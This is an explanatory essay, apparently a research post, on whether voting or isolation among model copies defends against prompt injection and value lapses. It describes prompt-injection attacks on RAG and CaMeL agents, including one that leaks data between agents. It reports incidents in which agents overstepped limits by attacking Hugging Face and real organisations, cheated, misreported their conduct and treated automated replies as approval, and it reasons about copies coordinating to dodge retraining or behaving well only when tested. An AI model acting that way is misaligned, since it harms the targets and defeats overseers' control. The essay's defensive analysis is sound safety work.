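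Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability, as in the formula for the error floor. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies agree, the result is safe from any change smaller than 0.64. If 99% agree, the distance is 1.16. The calculation covers every possible attack within that distance, including ones that nobody has thought of. In practice, the software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

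On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and guaranteed not to change its answer for any alteration within a distance of 0.5 on 49% of pictures. That distance is small. With colour values between 0 and 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range already reaches it. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, it is a change of about 0.0013 per value, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

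Smoothing guarantees only that an answer is stable, so it can also certify a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the size of the region in which the classifier is certain to keep giving the attacker's wrong answer. If the region of bad inputs is wider than the noise, the classifier gets most noisy copies wrong, and the majority vote is wrong too. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes another limitation, which is that ordinary Gaussian noise protects only a ball around the input, with the same radius in every direction.

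This scheme suits text poorly. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so texts that differ very little may need opposite answers. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can also write whole paragraphs. Some of the guarantees that researchers gave for language models in 2025 and 2026 therefore assume a limit on how many documents the attacker controls, but not on what those documents contain.

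### One passage per call

Many chatbots and search engines look up documents before answering and put the relevant passages into the model's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a single call reads all the passages, one bad passage can make the answer wrong. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small Llama model checked factual claims using passages, some of which had been altered. The model counted as fooled in 35.7% of cases with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three, compared with 0.4% with none.

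*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which gives each retrieved passage to a separate model call and combines the answers. Suppose a search returns ten passages for a multiple-choice question, and an attacker has written two of them. Of the eight calls given clean passages, six choose the right answer, one chooses a wrong answer, and one replies that its passage doesn't help. The attacker does best by making both corrupted passages support that wrong answer, but the right answer still wins by six votes to three.

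The attacker can add at most two votes to the runner-up, so the result is safe whenever the leader is more than two votes ahead among the clean passages. If the clean result is five to two, the attacker can only narrow it to five to four, but if it is four to two, the attacker can force a tie.

This guarantee holds even when all the copies share the same weaknesses, because most of them never receive the text that exploits those weaknesses. If the model followed every hostile instruction it read, the two corrupted passages would still produce only two bad votes. Xiang and colleagues even switched off random sampling, which would make the votes identical if every copy received the same input. The guarantee holds only up to a limited number of corrupted passages. In one test, with five of the ten passages corrupted, it covered none of the questions.

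Isolation also does not correct mistakes that the clean calls share. If the model misreads six clean passages in the same way, the system returns the wrong answer even if the attacker does nothing.

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords instead. Each call can add at most one to a keyword's count, and a final call receives only the keywords that reach a threshold. With two corrupted passages, the threshold must be at least three, because those passages can give any word a count of two. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate calls give to each possible next word. No call can give a word a probability above 1, so two corrupted passages can narrow the gap between the two leading words by at most two.

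Xiang and colleagues calculated how often RobustRAG's answer would be right whatever an attacker wrote in one of ten passages. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using RobustRAG was right 81% of the time without an attack and guaranteed to be right 71% of the time. When the news questions required short written answers, the keyword version of RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack but guaranteed to be right only 38% of the time. It was still right 72% of the time under actual prompt injection attacks, so its accuracy against the best possible attack is between 38% and 72%. Across the short-answer tests on Mistral and Llama 2, prompt injection attacks succeeded 66–97% of the time against an undefended system and 5–15% of the time against RobustRAG.

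The ten calls took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as a single call that read everything, because each prompt was much shorter. The greater drawback is that no call can combine facts from different passages. Putting several passages into each call improves the answers, but then one corrupted passage spoils a larger share of the votes. Xiang and colleagues left questions that require combining facts to future work and suggested breaking them into simpler ones.

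Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tried to recover some of what isolation loses. Their system also has separate calls answer from one document each, but uses those answers only to choose documents. A second, smaller model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring documents the search engine ranked higher, and a final call answers from the whole set. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, where either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked one contained a prompt injection. A language model judged the answers and scored the biographies out of 100.

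| | News questions: no attack | Attack in top document | Attack in bottom document | Biographies: no attack | Attack in top document | Attack in bottom document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Keyword counting lowered RobustRAG's score on the biographies by 20 points, while ReliabilityRAG lost hardly anything. But ReliabilityRAG's guarantee requires more. Shen and colleagues prove that if an attacker controls no more than a fifth of the documents, the chance of choosing a malicious one shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With eight clean documents, its chance of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two clean answers must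 be below one in 16, and the limit gets stricter as documents are added. The checker they used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one, but these figures cover all its mistakes, so they don't show whether it meets that limit. The final call to the model is also open to attack because it reads several documents together. An instruction that had no effect on the separate answers could pass the check and still influence the final one.

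*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from research on smoothing. The system forms groups of passages, converts each group into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half the groups. This requires most groups to contain no corrupted passages. Ten passages make 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two passages are corrupted, but only 21, fewer than half, if three are. The condition is harder to meet with larger groups. With two corrupted passages, only 56 of the 120 groups of three are clean.

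With a fifth of the passages corrupted, this method answered 71% of questions correctly on one test set, and the attacks succeeded 1% of the time. Tan and colleagues designed it to defend against false information, not prompt injection. They prove a limit on how far corrupted passages can shift the combined representation, but a small shift could still change the model's answer.

### Keeping hostile text away from the plan

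If an AI agent can both read and send email, a hidden instruction in a message might make it forward private messages to a stranger, which is more serious than a wrong answer. Developers can train the model to ignore such instructions or filter them out, but both approaches depend on a model recognising them. Developers can instead design the system so that the part that reads hostile text cannot act on it.

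*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) includes map-reduce among its six patterns. For example, to find the invoices in a folder, the system gives each file to a separate call, which may reply only yes or no. A hostile file can cause its own misclassification, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction, so the attack can't spread to the step that combines the replies. The system doesn't count votes across files. Each file affects only its own line in the results, so the other lines are safe even if most of the files are hostile.

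More complicated tasks need a plan. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but can't use tools. CaMeL, which researchers published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. If a user asks it to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, it works roughly as follows:

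1. The privileged model, which sees only the request, writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. The quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. The software stores the summary under a label without showing it to the privileged model, and keeps a record of where its contents came from.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks that record against a security policy, such as a rule about who may see the notes.

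Suppose the notes also contain an instruction to email them to an outsider. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it can't send email, and the program has no step that emails the outsider. CaMeL therefore doesn't depend on either model noticing the attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as treating the model as a black box and controlling how data moves around it. It also warns that the flexibility of CaMeL's planning language, a form of Python, makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

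An attacker can still influence the quarantined model's answers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states formally that an injection can't add a tool call but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. The summary might omit a deadline, or quote something private that the plan would then send. CaMeL's record of where data came from can prevent this kind of leak, but not every kind. Suppose the plan takes one action if the quarantined model answers yes and another if it answers no. An injection can make that answer depend on a private fact, and anyone who sees which action the agent took then learns the fact, even though no private text left the system.

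Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested what happens when several agents, each protected by CaMeL, work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. It got the data from a database agent, whose database contained a hidden instruction. Both agents correctly kept the data from their privileged models. But the coordinator then put the summary in its written request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

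Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is almost unavoidable when protected agents communicate in ordinary sentences and one of them uses a tool that returns untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model receives only a label in place of the data. Christiano's pointers work similarly, but a copy in meta-execution can also open a pointer and describe the contents in its own words. The next copy would then receive hostile text as part of an ordinary question, much as the messaging agent did.

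In tests with five language models on a benchmark of tasks for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no security policies, so they measured how well the design protects the plan but not how well it prevents leaks through the data. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer of the users' tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones.

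Both kinds of result are necessary, since a system that refused every request would also have an attack success rate of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that covers CaMeL and nine other defences, reports both attack success and the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completes when it is not under attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that some loss of usefulness is inevitable for now, because general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. It recommends that developers restrict what each agent can do.

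### From a few bad documents to a hostile input

Each of these methods protects a system by relying on something that the attacker can't control.

| Method | What it relies on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | The function's algebraic structure, and a program that is right on most inputs | Rare random failures |
| Randomised smoothing | A limit on the size of the change | Larger changes, and answers that were wrong already |
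| Isolate-then-vote | A limit on the number of corrupted passages | Questions on which the clean votes are close or wrong |
| CaMeL | A harmless request, kept apart from untrusted data | Wrong answers, and some leaks |

Security amplification can't rely on any of these. The attacks that worried Christiano include an argument that persuades a model to abandon its purpose, and the attacker may have written every word of it. Cutting such an argument into ten pieces gives ten pieces written by the attacker, with no clean majority to outvote them. The pieces also serve different functions. A system can ignore two of ten search results if each one answers the question, but removing two steps from an argument changes the argument.

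CaMeL can tolerate an entirely hostile document, but it needs a trustworthy request to build the plan from. In meta-execution, the request is part of the input that copies must split, and no copy has a trusted version of the whole task to compare the pieces with. Christiano's system does start with a fixed question, but that question is too general to determine a plan, so copies must work out the plan from material that may be hostile.

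The methods also use ordinary software for the steps that matter most to security. The software subtracts the results, counts the votes or checks the policy, and no text can make it do otherwise. Meta-execution leaves much of this work to the copies, which decide how to divide a question and how to interpret the replies. The map-reduce arrangement shows how much strict limits on replies can achieve, and Christiano's software applies similar limits when it extracts a final answer through yes-or-no questions. Messages between copies, however, can contain any text, and that freedom would allow the scheme to handle tasks nobody has planned for.

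The benchmarks also don't measure how hard it is to find an input that makes the system fail, which is what Christiano wanted to know. They report an average over a set of attacks. Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL reduced attack success to 0.2% on the benchmark, but Peters-Gill and colleagues could defeat the same design once they understood how its agents passed messages.

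## Do lapses in values correlate as mistakes do?

Most of the evidence that copies of a model fail together comes from wrong answers to questions, and value lapses might follow a different pattern. A model that has learned the wrong population for a country will repeat the mistake in nearly every call, but a model that breaks a rule under pressure might do so only now and then, depending on how its reasoning goes. Reports from 2026 on AI agents that attacked computer systems without permission describe both patterns. In one incident, over 90% of the agents that were in contact with one another when an attack began joined it. In another, most runs of the model chiefly responsible stayed within bounds. Neither incident was a clean test of correlation, because agents could influence one another.

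### Why copies might lapse together

Copies might lapse together because they all receive an input that leads them astray, because training gave them the same disposition, or because they reason alike and reach the same decision without communicating.

In Christiano's example, the clever argument that turns ten copies into saboteurs is an input they all share. If it sways most copies, a vote will confirm the lapse. Splitting could help if no piece of the argument is persuasive by itself. Keeping hostile documents away from most copies could also help. Developers can also train a model to resist such inputs, which lowers f(x) directly. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

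Even without an attacker, a request for something impossible can push a model towards cheating, and splitting the request among copies doesn't remove the pressure. If a programming task has no valid solution, the copy that receives the unsolvable part will face much the same pressure as a copy that receives the whole task.

A disposition is a tendency that appears across many situations, such as breaking rules when the alternative is to fail. Training can produce one by accident. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes certain tests, and some programs pass by exploiting flaws in the tests, the model may learn to cheat. All its copies inherit the tendency, so voting helps only in situations where the tendency is weak enough that f(x) stays below one half.

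Splitting a task among copies could weaken the effects of a disposition or hide them. A copy that sees only a fragment of the task may not notice that it could cheat, but it may also help other copies cheat without realizing it. Suppose one copy lists the files in a folder, another reads out the longest file, and a third arranges its contents as answers to an exam. If that file is the answer key, the system has cheated even though no copy had any reason to object.

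### Agreeing without communicating

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky claimed that plans to play AIs off against one another will stop working once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He thought any group of sufficiently intelligent AIs could probably behave as a single agent. Copies of one model would find it easier to coordinate, because a copy that knows the others have the same weights can use its own decision to predict theirs.

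Suppose three copies vote on a harmful change that each of them wants. A copy that supports the change and loses will face retraining. Each copy wants to win as much as it wants to avoid retraining, so it supports the change only if it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of winning. If it thinks each of the others has a 10% chance of supporting the change regardless of how it votes, it has only a 19% chance of getting the second vote it needs, so it votes against the change.

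Now suppose it reasons that the others have the same weights and the same prompt, so if it decides to support the change, each of them will do so 90% of the time. Its chance of winning is then at least 90%, so it votes in favour. The other copies reason the same way, and the harmful change passes without any of them sending a message. Requiring a unanimous vote wouldn't deter them, because each copy would still expect to win at least 80% of the time.

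Splitting or varying the prompts could make the copies less sure of one another, though a capable model might still guess what the other prompts contain. In this example, if the other two votes are independent of each other, the 90% would have to fall below about 30% before a copy would refrain from seeking a majority.

The argument assumes that the copies already want the harmful change. Reasoning alike doesn't give them that goal, but it can remove the fear of acting alone that kept them from pursuing it. It can also deter them, since a copy that expects thousands of others to cheat whenever it does might decide not to cheat because it concludes that someone would certainly notice.

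### Seven hundred agents and one refusal

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed about 1,300 transcripts with help from a researcher at Redwood Research for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

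The attack began with a shared input. Many of the agents had tasks that the permitted method could not solve. The test's creators estimate that this problem affects 30–40% of its targets. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers by other means, but believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

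OpenAI was not using such a check, so the answers the copies already had would have passed. The copies shared this factual mistake because they had read the same published description of the test. This is one way correlated mistakes can carry over to values, since copies that share a false belief about what they need to do may all break the same rule.

The mistake doesn't explain why the agents were willing to break the rule. METR found strong evidence that they often knew they were doing something unintended. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. A disposition to help colleagues is usually harmless, but it can spread a lapse when those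 colleagues are doing something wrong.

Communication made the agents' behaviour much more alike. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. The higher figure covers 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, so it is not an estimate of f(x) for copies that decide separately. It also excludes the much larger number of agents that never found the messages.

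Even so, most of the agents seem to have had the same reason of their own for joining, once another agent had shown them that the attack was possible. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as acting on a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

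The agents also had the same ideas at different times. One created a personal mailbox for messages, and about five hours later another did the same, apparently without knowing about the first. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. This shows how easily copies can arrive at the same plan. But these agents could ask each other, so it isn't evidence that they relied on one another to arrive at the same plan, as in Yudkowsky's argument.

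A few agents objected. One recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Another continued with the attack but held back from an action that could have disrupted Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had asked for consent dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed the email had made some of the discoveries that the attack depended on, so it was objecting only to that step.

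METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Its AI tools may have missed other refusals. Still, a handful of dissenters among about 700 participants could not have changed a majority vote. A veto could have stopped particular steps, but only if the system put each one to a copy willing to object. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came.

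The refusal also illustrates a drawback of splitting a task among copies. The agent that declined had inferred from several clues what another agent was probably trying to do. A copy that received only one of those clues might have had no reason to refuse.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a second incident in its *Incident Report* (2026). The report covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

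| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore lapsed in about 21% of its runs. If that were its failure rate on every input, a majority vote of three runs would reduce it to about 11%, and more votes would reduce it further. These lapses look much more like noise than the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face does.

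But the runs did not all have the same input. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. Mythos 5 might have lapsed often under some of these conditions and hardly ever under others. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the lapses, because agents also lapsed in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI notes that the agents may also have lapsed because nobody had told them explicitly how they could and could not use the internet.

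The runs were not independent either. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and it left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused what it had left behind. The nine runs with lapses may therefore reflect far fewer than nine separate decisions to break the rules, and the 19 actions are even weaker evidence of how often copies would lapse on their own.

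### What an average of 29.2% leaves open

In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations where agents could do no damage outside the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra, with its classifiers off, completed an unrequested supply chain attack (one that reaches its target through software the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

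An average of 29.2% could come from very different patterns across scenarios. As an illustration, suppose several copies of a model with this average vote on whether their system should carry out an attack. The table shows how often the system would attack if the model's rate were 29.2% in every scenario, if it were 58.4% in half of them and zero in the rest, or if the model always attacked in 29.2% of scenarios and never in the others.

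| | 29.2% in every scenario | 58.4% in half, never in the rest | Always in 29.2%, never in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy decides | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Majority of three | 20.6% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| Majority of a very large number | practically 0% | practically 50% | 29.2% |
| Any of three copies can veto | 2.5% | 10.0% | 29.2% |

A majority vote among enough copies could therefore eliminate the attacks, make them more common, or have no effect. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to run each scenario more than once. If one copy attacked, a second copy in the same scenario would also attack 29.2% of the time in the first case, 58.4% in the second and 100% in the third.

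Astra completed such attacks only occasionally once AISI's instructions named the local components it could target and ruled out everything else. Some of the original lapses may therefore have resulted from an unclear boundary, which would have affected all copies that received the same instructions. The lapses that remained are harder to attribute to a misunderstanding.

Comparing very different kinds of task also suggests that f(x) varies widely for value lapses. OpenAI simulated ordinary use of Codex, its programming agent, and counted serious misbehaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about 6 per 10,000, and 73 for Sol. AISI found a rate for Astra more than 400 times higher, although it measured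 a different kind of lapse under much more tempting conditions.

Suppose that one task in a thousand resembles AISI's simulations, the rest resemble the Codex tasks, and all tasks within a group have the same lapse rate. A single copy would then lapse on about 0.09% of all tasks. But if one copy had just lapsed, a second copy would lapse on the same task about 9% of the time, because the first lapse makes it much more likely that the task is one of the tempting ones that resemble AISI's simulations. If lapse rates also varied within the groups, the second copy's rate would be higher still. Value lapses can therefore be rare but strongly correlated, just as mistakes can.

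### Are shared faults easier to find?

A defender of using copies might reply that a shared fault is easier to find in testing than a random one. If every copy lapses on the same input, one call on that input exposes the problem. Developers can then reproduce the lapse, look for its cause and check whether a repair works. A lapse that occurs once in a thousand calls on the same input is much harder to study. After a repair, a tester would need about 3,000 calls on that input without a lapse to be reasonably sure that the rate had fallen.

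This advantage begins only when the tester has an input that triggers the lapse. Suppose testers call a model once on each of n randomly chosen inputs. If its average lapse rate is p, the chance of seeing no lapses is (1 − p)^n, whether the lapses are concentrated on a few inputs or spread across all of them. A model that always lapses on one input in a thousand is therefore as hard to catch this way as one that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of lapsing on every input.

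Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. So if testers find no lapses in 1,000 tests, they can be 95% confident that the average rate is below about 0.3%. This limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

Astra's results depend heavily on which situations are tested. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when given a hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In AISI's simulations, also without some of the usual safeguards, Astra did worse than Sol. These results can both be right because the two tests used different inputs.

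*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this pattern is what we would expect if OpenAI had trained away the faults it had found without fixing the underlying problem. It adds that in one OpenAI test, compliance with misaligned instructions from other agents fell from 52% for Sol to zero for Astra, while the improvement in realistic work environments was only two- or threefold. There are other explanations, though the post considers them difficult. Astra may have improved by different amounts in different settings. Also, AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it attempts, so Astra would look worse than Sol even if both were equally willing to attack.

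A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. AISI considers this the main limitation of its simulations, since agents that noticed signs of a simulation might have acted differently outside it. If a model always behaved well when it recognised a test, f(x) would be close to zero on every input testers tried, and repeating those inputs would not reveal how the model behaves in use. Copies would probably notice the same signs, so they could all pass the tests and then lapse together in use. Conversely, a model might attack only because it believes nothing is real.

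AISI found past incidents valuable for deciding which situations to test. It also said that an urgent and open technical question is how to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

### Asking a copy to check

A system could have one copy review another's proposed action instead of counting votes. This would work if a copy that is likely to commit a lapse can still recognise one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised their own lapses, describing their actions as out of scope but carrying on. A reviewer has no task of its own to complete, so it might act on the same judgement that the working copy ignored.

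AISI's other tests are less encouraging. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs of AISI's hacking tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI defined cheating as achieving a task's goal through an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action. When AISI questioned models afterwards, they often failed to admit what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. If a reviewing copy objected only that often, more than half of the attempts would pass review. This is only a rough guide, because a model that defends its own conduct may judge the same conduct more harshly in someone else's transcript.

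METR's investigation provides a closer example, because it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a company's code under an innocuous description, and the reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second reviewer to look again, the second reviewer replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents had approved the change.

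METR saw no specific sign that the reviewers were lying, but could not rule it out. Different instructions improved the results somewhat, but METR believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Only about one in ten of the transcripts in METR's main set came from a copy of Sol, so the reviewer was mostly a related model, not an identical one. METR reported no comparison with reviewers from another developer. Sol's leniency might therefore come from its similarity to the agents, as with judges that favour models like themselves, or from a general tendency to accept whatever account is in a transcript. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post of METR's report, asked whether METR could have used Anthropic's models or open-weight ones instead, which might have helped distinguish the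 two explanations.

In AISI's September simulations, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Such requests seem a natural point for review by another copy, but AISI's test doesn't show whether that copy would have refused them. The copy would be a poor safeguard if it shared the disposition that produced the request.

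A person or another kind of safeguard may fail for different reasons than a copy of the model would. In AISI's July incident, a human reviewer rejected the most serious attempt.

But different safeguards can also fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques, including iterated amplification, against seven possible causes of failure. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these causes, though with notable differences. One of the causes is a large or sudden increase in AI capability. AISI raises a similar concern about monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach), which could limit the damage from attacks like Astra's. Both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.
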